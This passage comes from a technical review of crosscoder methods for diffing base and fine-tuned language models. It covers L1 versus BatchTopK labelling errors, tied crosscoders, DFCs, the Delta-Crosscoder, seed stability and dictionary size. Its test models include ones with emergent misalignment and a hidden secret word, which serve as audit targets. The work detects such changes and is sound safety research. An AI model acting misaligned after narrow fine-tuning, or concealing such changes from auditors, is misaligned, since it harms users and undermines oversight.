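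In the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents had a ratio above 0.6, which Minder and colleagues count as a false attribution. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 1 of 134 did. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models:

| Models compared | L1: specific to the fine-tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific to the fine-tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
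| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

They report only one crosscoder of each design for each model pair, so the differences within a row could come from the design or the seed. But the L1 count is higher in all five rows, and it is at least 23 times the BatchTopK count wherever the latter isn't zero. Random variation between runs seems unlikely to produce such a large and consistent gap. Smaller differences are less reliable. For example, a second BatchTopK run on Llama 3.2 1B might well find 5 or 40 latents instead of 17.

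The false attributions do not explain the whole gap. Without them, the L1 crosscoder still has 1,044 chat-only latents on Gemma, compared with 133 for BatchTopK. The rest of the explanation lies in the cut-off. Minder and colleagues also counted latents whose error and reconstruction ratios were both below a given limit, taking the latents with the highest Δnorm from each crosscoder:

| Both ratios below | L1 | BatchTopK |
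|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

By this measure, BatchTopK found more chat-specific latents than L1 at every limit. At a limit of 0.4 it found 979, but at most 134 of these have a Δnorm of 0.9 or higher, so that cut-off excludes at least 845. Comparing 3,176 with 134 is therefore misleading, because the cut-off includes many shared concepts for L1 and excludes many chat-specific ones for BatchTopK.

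Δnorm is still a reasonable guide in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where its correlation is 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the lowest error ratios are often not those with the highest Δnorm. The most active L1 latents also tend to have the highest error ratios (a rank correlation of 0.83), but BatchTopK latents do not show this pattern.

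### Do the latents affect behavior?

Latent Scaling was designed to expose the errors of L1 training, so a different kind of test is a useful check. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations on 512 chat conversations and added the contributions f·d of selected latents. They fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical, so adding a set of latents that captures what makes the chat model different should lower it.

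With all latents included, both designs lowered the divergence by the same amount: 59% over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens tested. So the two dictionaries contain similar amounts of information about the behavioral difference. The designs differed when Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by Δnorm and tested the top and bottom halves. For BatchTopK, the top half lowered the divergence on early tokens by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. For L1, the top half did the same as the bottom half or worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the best half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

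This is strong evidence that the two crosscoders differ more in how their latents are labeled than in which changes they capture. The L1 dictionary contains the useful latents, but Δnorm doesn't identify them.

Neither dictionary is complete, though. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioral difference as the part it reconstructed, so two crosscoders could agree on every latent and still miss the same differences.

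#### The same themes in both crosscoders

Minder and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent, then testing whether the description could be used to identify new text on which the latent was active. The L1 latents that did worst on Latent Scaling also had clearly worse descriptions, while those that did best were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents. Among the BatchTopK latents, interpretability showed no such trend with Latent Scaling results.

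Some of the good latents have the same theme in both crosscoders:

| Theme | Crosscoder | Latent | Rank by Δnorm among chat-only latents | Share of activity on chat formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests beyond the model's knowledge | L1 | 57717 | 2,598 of 3,176 | 93% |
| Requests beyond the model's knowledge | BatchTopK | 6583 | 3 of 134 | 39% |
| Questions about Gemma itself and its opinions | L1 | 68066 | 2,686 of 3,176 | 72% |
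| Questions about Gemma itself and its opinions | BatchTopK | 2138 | 47 of 134 | 28% |

These latents rank below more than 2,500 others in the L1 list. The last column suggests that the pairs are not exact counterparts, because the L1 latents are active mostly on the marker tokens that structure a conversation, and the BatchTopK latents mostly on other text. The designs agree on these two themes by description. Without the cosines between the decoder vectors and the correlations between the activations, it is unclear whether they would agree under a stricter test.

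Latent Scaling also measures the errors in the smaller L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues published. In that crosscoder, 17.7% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents. Minder and colleagues describe this overlap as similar to the overlap in their own L1 crosscoder, but the error ratios were even higher in the smaller one.

### Autoencoders in place of a crosscoder

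Part of the same team later asked whether a crosscoder was needed, partly because its chat-specific latents are unusually active even with BatchTopK. As alternatives, they trained two ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders on the same Gemma layer, one to reconstruct the chat model's activations and the other to reconstruct the chat model's activations minus the base model's. They then used Latent Scaling to identify the chat-specific latents in each.

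Both autoencoders had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and these were active about as often as other latents. In a version of the KL test, the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference closed about 60% of the gap between the models, and the part it missed also closed about 60%. The difference autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88%, and the part it missed closed 30%. A small version of the difference autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, still closed 82%.

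The difference autoencoder also avoids the choice between one shared latent and a pair of mirror latents, because a concept with the same direction and strength in both models cancels out in the subtraction. That choice is one possible reason for retrained L1 crosscoders to give different results. The difference autoencoder could still vary between seeds for the reasons that affect other autoencoders.

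However, its latents represent changes in activation, which need not be new concepts. A concept that both models have, but that is stronger in the chat model, leaves a remainder after subtraction and can get a latent. Subtraction also requires the two models to represent concepts in the same coordinates, which is a reasonable assumption for a base model and its fine-tuned version but not for Llama and Qwen. These were early results, and the team noted that such methods are hard to judge objectively without model pairs whose differences are known.

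### Mirror latents and the tied crosscoder

Some mirror latents reflect a real difference in how two models use the same concept. If the base model uses a concept on some text and the chat model uses it on other text, no single latent can represent both uses, because a latent has the same activation for both models.

A small experiment shows how fine-tuning can cause this. One copy of Gemma 2 2B was fine-tuned to predict "blue" and "green" where each belonged. A second copy was fine-tuned the same way, but with the two colors swapped half the time. A crosscoder trained on the two copies had a latent specific to each, and both latents promoted the words "blue" and "green". Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The two copies shared the same concept but had learned to use it differently.

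The tied crosscoder is a design that allows for this. It arranges latents in groups of three, with activations s, u and v but only two decoder vectors:

â = Σ (s + u) d_A

b̂ = Σ (s + v) d_B

The activation s represents the concept in both models, u represents it only in model A, and v only in model B. To encourage the crosscoder to use s, the design multiplies the L1 penalty on u and v by a factor η. With activations of 2, vectors of length 1 and η = 2, the penalty is 4 for representing a concept through s and 8 for representing it through u and v together. In an ordinary L1 crosscoder, the penalty would be 4 either way, so it would not favor shared latents over mirror latents.

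A tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups, trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, gives some examples of how fine-tuning reuses concepts. One group is active for the chat model alone when the assistant refuses a request, and for the base model alone on refusals in ordinary web text. Another group is also active on the assistant's refusals, but it is active for the base model alone on legal and medical disclaimers.

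In this crosscoder, every group that was sometimes active for the chat model alone was active more often for both models together, so by this measure nothing in the chat model was completely new. This result and the 134 chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found can both be right. An ordinary crosscoder can label a refusal latent chat-only because the base model doesn't represent refusal on the conversations where that latent is active. The tied crosscoder would record the same situation as a shared concept that the chat model uses in some additional cases.

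The preference for shared activity also depends partly on η. The experiment used only η = 2, and a smaller value might leave some groups with almost no shared activity. Reporting the ratio of chat-only to shared activity instead of a yes-or-no label could make runs easier to compare, since a small change in the ratio would no longer flip a label. Nobody seems to have measured how much the ratio varies between seeds.

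### The standard crosscoder and the DFC

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a standard BatchTopK crosscoder with their DFC on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The DFC reserves part of its dictionary for each model. Both designs explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, and descriptions of their latents were 87.8% accurate in both cases. Because these usual measures did not distinguish the designs, comparing them required a measure of whether a latent is really specific to one model.

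Relative decoder norm could not serve, because it is fixed in advance for reserved latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken built an exclusivity score that does not use the crosscoder's own labels:

1. They trained a linear map that converts activations from model A into activations of model B as accurately as possible.
2. They used the map to convert a latent's decoder vector from model A into a vector for model B.
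3. They steered model A with the original vector and model B with the converted one, and had both respond to generic prompts.
4. Claude 4.1 Opus rated how similar the two effects were, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

A score of 5 means that the effect did not carry over to the other model. The researchers sampled 500 latents per category from each crosscoder and kept those that were active and interpretable and had a clear effect when used for steering. They drew the DFC's model-specific latents at random from the reserved sets, while for the standard crosscoder they took the 500 latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms for each model.

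The DFC's scores were concentrated at 5. The standard crosscoder's scores formed two groups, with many more latents at 1. For the shared latents, the two designs had nearly identical distributions. If anything, the sampling favored the standard crosscoder, since its most extreme latents were compared with a random selection from the DFC.

#### Can the score be trusted?

A high score may reflect a failure of the map or the judge rather than a difference between the models. The map minimizes average error over all text, so it can be inaccurate for a direction that matters on only a few tokens. A converted vector that is too weak to change model B's output would also look like a difference between the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of the judge's ratings by hand. Even if all 25 had been right, the judge's error rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%.

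Jiralerspong and Bricken's own random sample of latents with a perfect score partly supports the objection. It includes latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather on the Llama side, and for software installation on Linux, the Django web framework and dowries on the Qwen side. Both models surely have all of these concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity refers to the representation: a direction in one model has no direct linear counterpart in the other. But it would be odd if winter weather had no such counterpart, and a poor map seems at least as likely an explanation.

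The comparison between designs is more robust than any single score, because both sets of latents went through the same map and the same judge. A general weakness in the map or the judge would affect both designs, and the matching results for shared latents suggest that it did. The comparison could still mislead if a weakness affects reserved latents more. If they respond to rarer topics than the standard crosscoder's most extreme latents, the map may be worse for them, which alone would raise their scores. Comparing latents that are active equally often would test this.

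The evidence is better for the two main political latents. Steering with the CCP alignment latent changed Qwen's answers across 30 prompts but had almost no effect on Llama's, and the American exceptionalism latent affected Llama but not Qwen.

#### One broad latent or several narrow ones

The designs also seemed to find different features. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison, the first seed of the DFC had several narrow latents about China, while the standard crosscoder had one broad latent for authoritarian governments, oppression and censorship, especially in China and North Korea. On the Llama side, the standard crosscoder had a latent for partisan American political language.

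That broad China latent closely resembles the one that the DFC found with its second seed, so both designs found this concept. But it was less prominent in the standard crosscoder, where it ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm. The American politics latent ranked 6,063rd. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that a list of 1,310 latents, the number the 1% DFC reserves for each model, would have missed both. But the 5% DFC reserves 6,554 per model, and a list of that length would have included them.

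The narrower topics are harder to assess. The standard crosscoder may have no latent for Taiwan, or it may have one that counts as shared because its two decoder vectors are similar in length. A shared latent would be unsurprising, since Llama has presumably also learned about Taiwan's political status from its training text. Searching all of the standard crosscoder's latents for these topics, regardless of relative decoder norm, would show which explanation is right.

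Seed effects are a serious problem here because there was only one run of the standard crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken credit that run with two political topics, compared with nine for the DFC's first seed and three for its second. The two DFC runs differ only in seed, yet only the first looks clearly better than the standard crosscoder. The comparison also depends on how topics are scored. The 3% run had a latent for partisan conflict in American politics, but the paper's summary lists the American politics topic only for the standard crosscoder.

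#### Mirror latents in the reserved sets

Many of the safety-related latents in one model's reserved set had a close equivalent in the other's. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken counted 51 flagged latents for cybersecurity and hacking on the Qwen side and 35 on the Llama side, although the two models refuse harmful requests in similar ways. They suggest that the models may implement the same behavior through different mechanisms. Whether or not they are right, labeling one of these latents "specific to Qwen" is weak evidence that the models behave differently. The political latents were an exception, as the researchers found no Llama latent for alignment with the Chinese government and no Qwen latent for American exceptionalism.

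Jiralerspong and Bricken also had problems with mirror latents in their preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, but did not investigate why. One likely reason is that a DFC's shared latents, like a standard crosscoder's, cannot represent a concept that the models use on different text. The DFC's results on Llama and Qwen therefore only weakly support using it to study what fine-tuning changed.

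### A dense model and a mixture-of-experts model

The "shared" label can also be doubtful. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model from scratch, each with five layers, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's-level stories. A standard crosscoder on the two models classed many latents as shared even though each latent's two decoder vectors were nearly at right angles. They concluded that the standard design overestimates how much the models have in common.

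The cosines alone don't establish that. Nothing forces two independently trained models to use the same direction for the same concept, so even a perfectly shared concept could have unrelated directions. The toy data for the DFC was designed to have this property. Such a latent is shared because it is active on the same tokens in both models and helps reconstruct both. Steering each model with its own decoder vector, or removing the latent from each, could test whether it also has the same meaning in both.

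Chaudhari and colleagues then switched to a DSF design, in which some latents, called designated latents, have a single decoder vector for both models. Penalty ratios of 0.1 to 0.2, which had worked for fine-tuned models, gave poor reconstructions, so the team needed a ratio of about 0.7. Their final version combined designated latents with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance. The designated latents had a cosine similarity of about 1 between the two models' decoder vectors, as expected from the design. Many other latents that counted as shared still had low cosines, and some had a cosine of about −1, meaning their two vectors pointed in opposite directions.

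One possible explanation for these opposite vectors is that they correct the designated latents. Any two directions d_A and d_B can be written as

d_A = m + e

d_B = m − e

where m is their average and e is half their difference. A designated latent can supply m to both models, and an ordinary latent active on the same tokens can add e to one and −e to the other. The ordinary latent's vectors are equally long, so its relative decoder norm is exactly 0.5 and it counts as shared, although all it represents is a difference between the models. This is a conjecture, but comparing the activations of these latents with those of the designated ones would test it.

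For a base model and its fine-tuned version, cosines are more informative because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights. In the Gemma crosscoders of Minder and colleagues, the two vectors had a cosine above 0.9 for 90% of shared latents with L1 but only 61% with BatchTopK. About 24,000 BatchTopK latents therefore count as shared but have noticeably different directions in the two models, compared with 134 that count as chat-only. Some of these differences may be noise in rarely active latents, but others could be changes from fine-tuning that a list based on decoder length would not show.

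### Separating the design from the seed

None of these comparisons on real models used several seeds for both designs. The gap between L1 and BatchTopK is large and consistent enough to trust anyway, but the difference in the number of political topics between the standard crosscoder and the DFC is not.

A fuller test would train each design three times on the same base and chat models, giving three pairs of runs within each design and nine between designs. If two BatchTopK runs shared 50% of their chat-specific latents, and a BatchTopK run shared 45% with an L1 run, most of the disagreement between the designs would be ordinary variation between runs. If the figures were 90% and 45%, most of the disagreement would come from the difference in design.

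Such a test would need one definition of "chat-specific" for all designs. The relative decoder norm would not work, because the same cut-off means different things with L1 and BatchTopK and is meaningless in a DFC. Latent Scaling could work for a base model and its fine-tuned version, since it needs only a latent's activation and its chat decoder vector.

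## Changing dictionary size, sparsity and training length

Two groups comparing the same pair of models will usually choose different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and amounts of training text, and there is no agreed way to set them. Kassem and colleagues ran the most direct test of dictionary size as a side experiment while developing a crosscoder for very small changes.

### The Delta-Crosscoder

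Narrow fine-tuning teaches a model one specific thing, such as a false fact about baking. It changes the activations only slightly, so a latent that represents the change barely reduces the reconstruction error, and the crosscoder tends to learn shared latents instead.

The Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss on the difference between the two models. If a is the base model's activation vector and b is the fine-tuned model's, this delta loss is

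|(b − a) − Σ f (d_B − d_A)|²

The sum leaves out the 20% of the dictionary that Kassem and colleagues designate as shared. Shared latents help with ordinary reconstruction and are allowed more active latents, but only the other 80% can reduce the delta loss. Unlike the reserved latents of a DFC, each of these non-shared latents still has a decoder vector for both models, and its relative decoder norm can take any value.

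Kassem and colleagues also changed the training text. They took 200,000 prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and then ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to reflect its fine-tuning, so the two models' activations should differ more on them. This text made up about 20 million of roughly 200 million training tokens. The rest was web text, chatbot conversations and, where available, the fine-tuning data itself.

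They gave the delta loss a weight of 0.005 because larger weights worsened reconstruction and smaller ones captured the differences less well. They report no run without that loss, so it is unclear how much of the method's success comes from it rather than from the divided dictionary or the added text.

### Ten models with a known change

Six of the ten fine-tuned models in the test set show emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples also makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kassem and colleagues counted a method as successful on a model if it produced a latent that changed the relevant behavior when used for steering and was most active on passages that fit that behavior.

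| What fine-tuning taught | Model | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking advice | Llama 3.2 | yes | no | no | no |
| False result of a Kansas abortion vote | Llama 3.2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hinting at the secret word "gold" | Gemma 2 9B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Liking cats, learned from number sequences | Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | yes | yes | no |
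| Emergent misalignment (three models) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Emergent misalignment (three models) | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The baking result is one of the clearest. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when steered with the latent. The result for cats was weaker because steering made the base model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

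Kassem and colleagues report no repeated runs, but their results hint at how reproducible success is. The three older crosscoder designs succeeded on every Qwen model with emergent misalignment and failed on every such Llama model. The crosscoders were trained separately, so the results should have been more mixed if success depended mostly on chance differences between runs. This is evidence about whether retraining would find any latent that works, but not about whether it would find the same one.

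Kassem and colleagues claim no false positives, but they count a false positive when a method finds nothing for a model, which is normally called a miss. Of the three latents they examined for each model, only the top one affected the behavior in most cases, so some of the others were false positives in the usual sense.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper also compares its method with the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary. The lens translates activation differences into words, and an AI agent then questions the model to refine its guess about the fine-tuning. For the Delta-Crosscoder, a language model guessed from five passages and two steered responses, without questioning the fine-tuned model. The methods scored about equally on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both got the maximum score on the secret word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the cat preference.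 Its scores came from an earlier paper with a different procedure, so the comparison is rough. But where the two methods agree, the finding can't be an accident of how one dictionary divided a concept.

### One or two latents become six

The dictionaries in these experiments had an expansion factor of 5, or between 10,240 and 20,480 latents. Kassem and colleagues then tried a factor of 32, or about 114,000 latents. They don't name the model, but the number fits Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B, whose activation vectors have 3,584 entries. It was probably a Qwen model with emergent misalignment, since they describe the latents as related to harmful behaviors. They don't mention seeds or say whether the larger dictionary was trained for longer.

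The distributions of R and of the cosine between each latent's two decoder vectors stayed much the same with the larger dictionary. The small dictionary typically had one or two dominant latents for the fine-tuned behavior, while the large one had about six, associated with distinct harmful behaviors. Steering worked with each of them. Kassem and colleagues conclude that their findings are robust to dictionary size and that a larger dictionary only adds detail.

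This is a reasonable conclusion about behavior. An auditor with either dictionary would learn that fine-tuning had made the model harmful and could use a latent to bring out the harm. The count is less stable. It rose by a factor of three to six while the dictionary grew by a factor of 6.4, so an auditor who reported two added features with the small dictionary would have reported six with the large one. The rule of examining three latents per model would also have covered all the dominant latents in the small dictionary but only half of those in the large one.

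Whether the individual latents survive depends on how similar the six are to one another. Suppose the broad latent's vector is the sum of n equally long vectors, and every pair of these has cosine c. Its cosine with each of them is

√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

For six vectors at right angles, this is 0.41, well below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. The broad latent would match the narrow ones only if c were about 0.39 or more. Kassem and colleagues write that the larger dictionary preserves the underlying direction and divides it among several latents, but they give no cosines between the two dictionaries. One could check their claim by measuring how much of the broad latent's vector lies in the space spanned by the six narrow ones. A random vector in 3,584 dimensions would have only about 4% of its length in that space, so a high figure would be convincing evidence that the narrow latents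 together preserve the broad latent's direction.

Steering can succeed with both dictionaries even if no latents match. In the right-angle example, if all vectors have the same length, adding a narrow vector at strength 200 moves the activations as far along the broad direction as adding the broad vector at strength 82. Kassem and colleagues used strengths of up to 200. Steering over such a wide range can show that two latents affect the same behavior, but it is a poor test of whether they are the same latent.

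Comparing the results with other work could also show whether the small dictionary's latent is a mixture. In one Qwen model, the dominant latent had a cosine of about 0.17 with directions for misbehaving personas, while earlier work found latents with cosines close to 0.4. Kassem and colleagues suspect that their latent combines several kinds of misbehavior. If so, some of the six narrower latents should have higher cosines with those directions.

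#### What stays the same in the distributions

The stable distributions are weaker evidence than they may seem, because most latents have an R close to 0.5 and a histogram would look the same even if every latent in the tail were different. The tail is also very short. In a run without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had an R of 0.525 (printed as 52.5, presumably a percentage). Kassem and colleagues call this comparable to runs that included the data. At that R, one of the latent's decoder vectors is only about 11% longer than the other, and the latent would count as shared under all the cut-offs in other crosscoder studies. In the control with two identical models, the highest R was 0.506.

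By the usual cut-offs, both dictionaries would probably have zero model-specific latents. Here, "specific to fine-tuning" refers to latents at the top of a ranking, confirmed by steering.

The run without fine-tuning data is also a kind of retraining test. Kassem and colleagues did it for emergent misalignment and for the Kansas vote, and found latents with the same themes as before. But the new Kansas latent had a noticeably different effect on the fine-tuned model. With the fine-tuning data included, subtracting the latent's vector stopped the model from making false claims about the vote. Without that data, the model made the claims even when they subtracted the vector. They treat the two results as equivalent, and the base model did respond in opposite ways to adding and subtracting the vector.

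### Two L1 crosscoders for Gemma

The L1 crosscoders that Kissane and colleagues and Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B are a tempting pair for judging the effect of dictionary size, but their other settings differ too:

| | Kissane and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Active latents per token | 81 | about 100 |
| Web text | The Pile | FineWeb |
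| Format of chat text | Plain "User" and "Assistant" labels | Gemma's official formatting |
| Training tokens | 400 million | 200 million, used twice |
| Initial decoder length | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Variance explained, base and chat | 78% and 78% | 84% and 85% |
| Chat-only latents | 265 (1.6%) | 3,176 (4.3%) |
| Base-only latents | 98 (0.6%) | 1,437 (1.9%) |
| Shared latents | 14,652 (89%) | 53,569 (73%) |

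The two groups also used different training code. Kissane and colleagues left out the token that opens every text, because its activations are often unusually large, while Minder and colleagues don't mention doing so.

The larger crosscoder has 12 times as many chat-only latents as the smaller one and nearly 15 times as many base-only latents. If the missing chat formatting were the main reason for the smaller crosscoder's lower chat-only count, one would expect that count to differ much more than the base-only count. The similar ratios suggest that something else contributes, but they aren't conclusive, because the formatting is unfamiliar to the base model and could produce base-only latents too.

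Shared latents may have crowded out model-specific latents in the smaller dictionary, which would explain why both models gained them in the larger one. The fall in the shared percentage from 89% to 73% fits this explanation. But the extra latents could also be errors of L1 training, since Latent Scaling showed that two thirds of the larger crosscoder's chat-only latents were false attributions.

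The reanalysis of the smaller crosscoder does not settle this. Minder and colleagues found the same kinds of error there, but only 1.1% of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the central half of the range for shared latents, and some were clearly distinct. They don't report how many latents were falsely attributed by the criterion they used for their own crosscoder, so the two crosscoders can't be compared with the errors removed.

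Both crosscoders are public, so one could compare them more informatively without new training. For each of the 265 chat-only latents in the smaller crosscoder, one could search the larger crosscoder for latents that have similar chat vectors and are active on the same text. If feature splitting explains part of the higher count, many of the 265 should have several narrower counterparts. A low match rate would be harder to interpret because the crosscoders also differ in other ways. Isolating the effect of dictionary size would require training a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the text and with the settings that Minder and colleagues used, with several seeds at each size.

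### Changing only the sparsity

The two BatchTopK baselines of Kassem and colleagues appear to differ only in k. Doubling k from 200 to 400 didn't lead to success on any additional model. The k = 400 version also failed on the cat preference, where the k = 200 version had succeeded, though another passage in the paper gives both versions a total of four successes. This suggests that standard crosscoders don't fail on narrow fine-tuning simply because too few latents can be active at once. The paper doesn't give counts of model-specific latents for either version.

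Doubling k also changed how much of the dictionary was in use. On one Qwen model with emergent misalignment, the share of dead latents rose from 13% to 64%, which left 6,386 working latents instead of 15,601. The share rose from 8% to 58% on the model that likes cats, but fell from 20% to 12% on the Gemma model. Even without any change in k, 22% of the Delta-Crosscoder's latents were dead on the same misaligned Qwen model and 64% on the model that likes cats. Two crosscoders with the same nominal size can therefore have very different numbers of working latents, so studies of dictionary size should report how many are in use.

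*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports a more systematic sweep of 12 standard crosscoders and 36 DFCs. It covers two dictionary sizes (8,192 and 16,384), three values of k (45, 90 and 160) and, for the DFCs, three reserved shares (3%, 5% and 10%). Half of the crosscoders also have an extra penalty on model-specific latents. The sweep includes sets of three crosscoders that differ only in k, as a test of sparsity requires. But there are 48 combinations of settings and 48 crosscoders, which suggests that each combination was trained only once, so a difference between any two crosscoders could still come from the seed. Also, k cannot affect the number of reserved latents in the DFCs.

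No published comparison of L1 crosscoders seems to vary λ alone and count the model-specific latents. The simplified calculation for Complete Shrinkage predicts that λ affects this count. In the earlier example, the latent had a Δnorm of 0.94 with λ = 0.4 and counted as chat-only. With λ = 0.2 and the same models, its Δnorm would be 0.89, which is below the cut-off. Minder and colleagues raised their penalty slightly for the second pass through the data, but they give counts only for the finished crosscoder.

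Researchers usually choose these settings by how well the crosscoder reconstructs activations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, accepts a combination of dictionary size and k if the crosscoder explains more than 75% of the variance with at most 250 active latents in each model. Two crosscoders can meet that standard and still divide concepts differently. The paper also fits its cut-offs for sorting latents separately to each run. This may suit each run better, but a retrained crosscoder could then give a different count because the latents changed, the cut-offs moved, or both.

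### Training budgets

The amount of training also varies widely, especially relative to dictionary size. The table includes *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains one crosscoder on a student model before training, the same model after training, and its teacher. The figure for the tool-use sweep assumes that the sweep's batch size is measured in tokens.

| Source | Latents | Sparsity | Training tokens | Tokens per latent |
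|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | 16,384 | L1, 81 active | 400 million | 24,000 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | 16,384 | L1 | 400 million | 24,000 |
| Kassem and colleagues | 10,240 to 20,480 | BatchTopK, k = 200, doubled for shared latents | 200 million | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* | 32,768 | BatchTopK, k = 50 | 400 million | 12,000 |
| Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | L1 or BatchTopK, about 100 active | 200 million, used twice | 5,400 |
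| Jiralerspong and Bricken | 131,072 | BatchTopK, k = 200 | 100 million | 760 |
| *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* | 8,192 or 16,384 | k = 45, 90 or 160 | 9 million | 1,100 or 560 |
| Delisle and Tan | 8,192 | TopK | 3 million | 370 |

Short training matters most for rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens appears about 4,000 times in 400 million tokens, 1,000 times in 100 million and 30 times in 3 million. With few examples, a latent's direction may still depend heavily on its starting point. Rare differences between models are especially prone to this problem. In the toy data of Jiralerspong and Bricken, exclusive concepts also took longer to appear than shared ones.

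Stopping training early could also affect the labels. If the decoder lengths start out equal, as they did for Minder and colleagues, and training ends while some latents are still moving toward the cut-off, the count of latents past the cut-off will be too low. Which latents have passed it by then could vary from run to run.

The Delta-Crosscoder size test may also have this problem. If both dictionaries were trained on 200 million tokens and the smaller one had 17,920 latents, the smaller had about 11,000 tokens per latent and the larger about 1,700. Some differences between them could then come from less training per latent rather than from the larger size.

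However, crosscoders trained on few tokens can still agree fairly well. Delisle and Tan used the fewest tokens of all, yet about 70% of active latents reappeared in their comparison of two training checkpoints. That figure is only weak evidence about rare differences between models.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a crosscoder has trained for long enough. In the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, the explained variance on held-out text hardly changed in the second pass, but latents could still have changed direction or label. This could be tested by training two crosscoders with different seeds and comparing their latents at 100, 200 and 400 million tokens. If the match rate between the runs had levelled off for shared latents but was still rising for chat-only latents, finding the differences between the models would need longer training than the reconstruction suggests.

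## What instability means for claims about fine-tuning

If a latent fails to reappear when the crosscoder is retrained with a new seed, that badly weakens some claims about fine-tuning and hardly affects others. Researchers may claim that fine-tuning created a feature, that it created a certain number of features, that their list of changes is complete, that they found no worrying change, or that a direction controls a new behavior. The available recurrence rates for individual model-specific features come from a comparison of Llama and Qwen, which different companies developed, so applying them to a base model and its fine-tuned version is an inference.

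### "Fine-tuning created this feature"

To support this claim, a researcher has to show that the fine-tuned model has the feature and that the base model lacks it. Fine-tuning must have caused any such difference, because it is the only thing that separates the two models. For Llama and Qwen, the cause of a difference is also uncertain, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claims about whether the features they found came from deliberate training or arose unintentionally from the data.

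If a latent has no counterpart in a second run, it may be just one of several ways to divide up the same activations, though its direction could still matter to the model. Finding the counterpart as a shared latent casts more doubt on the claim about fine-tuning, because the second run then used the same direction to reconstruct the base model.

Latent Scaling can test the claim without a second training run. If the direction is much stronger in the fine-tuned model's activations, the models really do differ on the text tested, even if another crosscoder has no latent for that direction.

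But a difference of this kind doesn't show that the concept is new. Jiralerspong and Bricken distinguish between a model-specific representation and a model-specific concept. Their latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party does not imply that Llama lacks the concept. They claim only that Qwen represents it in its own way, and that the difference shows in Qwen's behavior.

Kassem and colleagues cite earlier work on emergent misalignment in which the directions that control the behavior exist in both models but become reliably active only after fine-tuning. In such a case, it would be wrong to say that fine-tuning created the direction, because it only made the model use the direction on certain requests. A seed test might not expose this mistake, because every run could label the latent as specific to the fine-tuned model if the base model seldom uses the direction on the crosscoder's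 training text.

### "Fine-tuning created this many features"

The count of model-specific latents can change while the models stay the same. The Delta-Crosscoder had one or two dominant latents, but about six with a larger dictionary. Even a stable count may reflect how many model-specific latents the dictionary has room for, and the true number of differences between the models could be much larger.

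Comparing latent counts between fine-tuning methods is safer than interpreting the counts themselves. Suppose three seeds give 120, 134 and 150 model-specific latents for one method, and 15, 17 and 22 for another, with all other settings equal. The gap between the methods is much larger than the variation between seeds, so it would be reasonable to conclude that the first method changed more of what this kind of crosscoder can detect, even if none of the latents match across seeds.

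Some measures of how much fine-tuning changed a model depend less on how a dictionary divides that change into latents. One is the number of dimensions that the model-specific latents span. If one run finds six latents close to a single plane and another finds three in the same plane, both sets span about two dimensions. Another measure is how much of the behavioral difference the latents account for when a researcher adds them to the base model's activations, as Minder and colleagues did for Gemma.

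### "This list of changes is complete"

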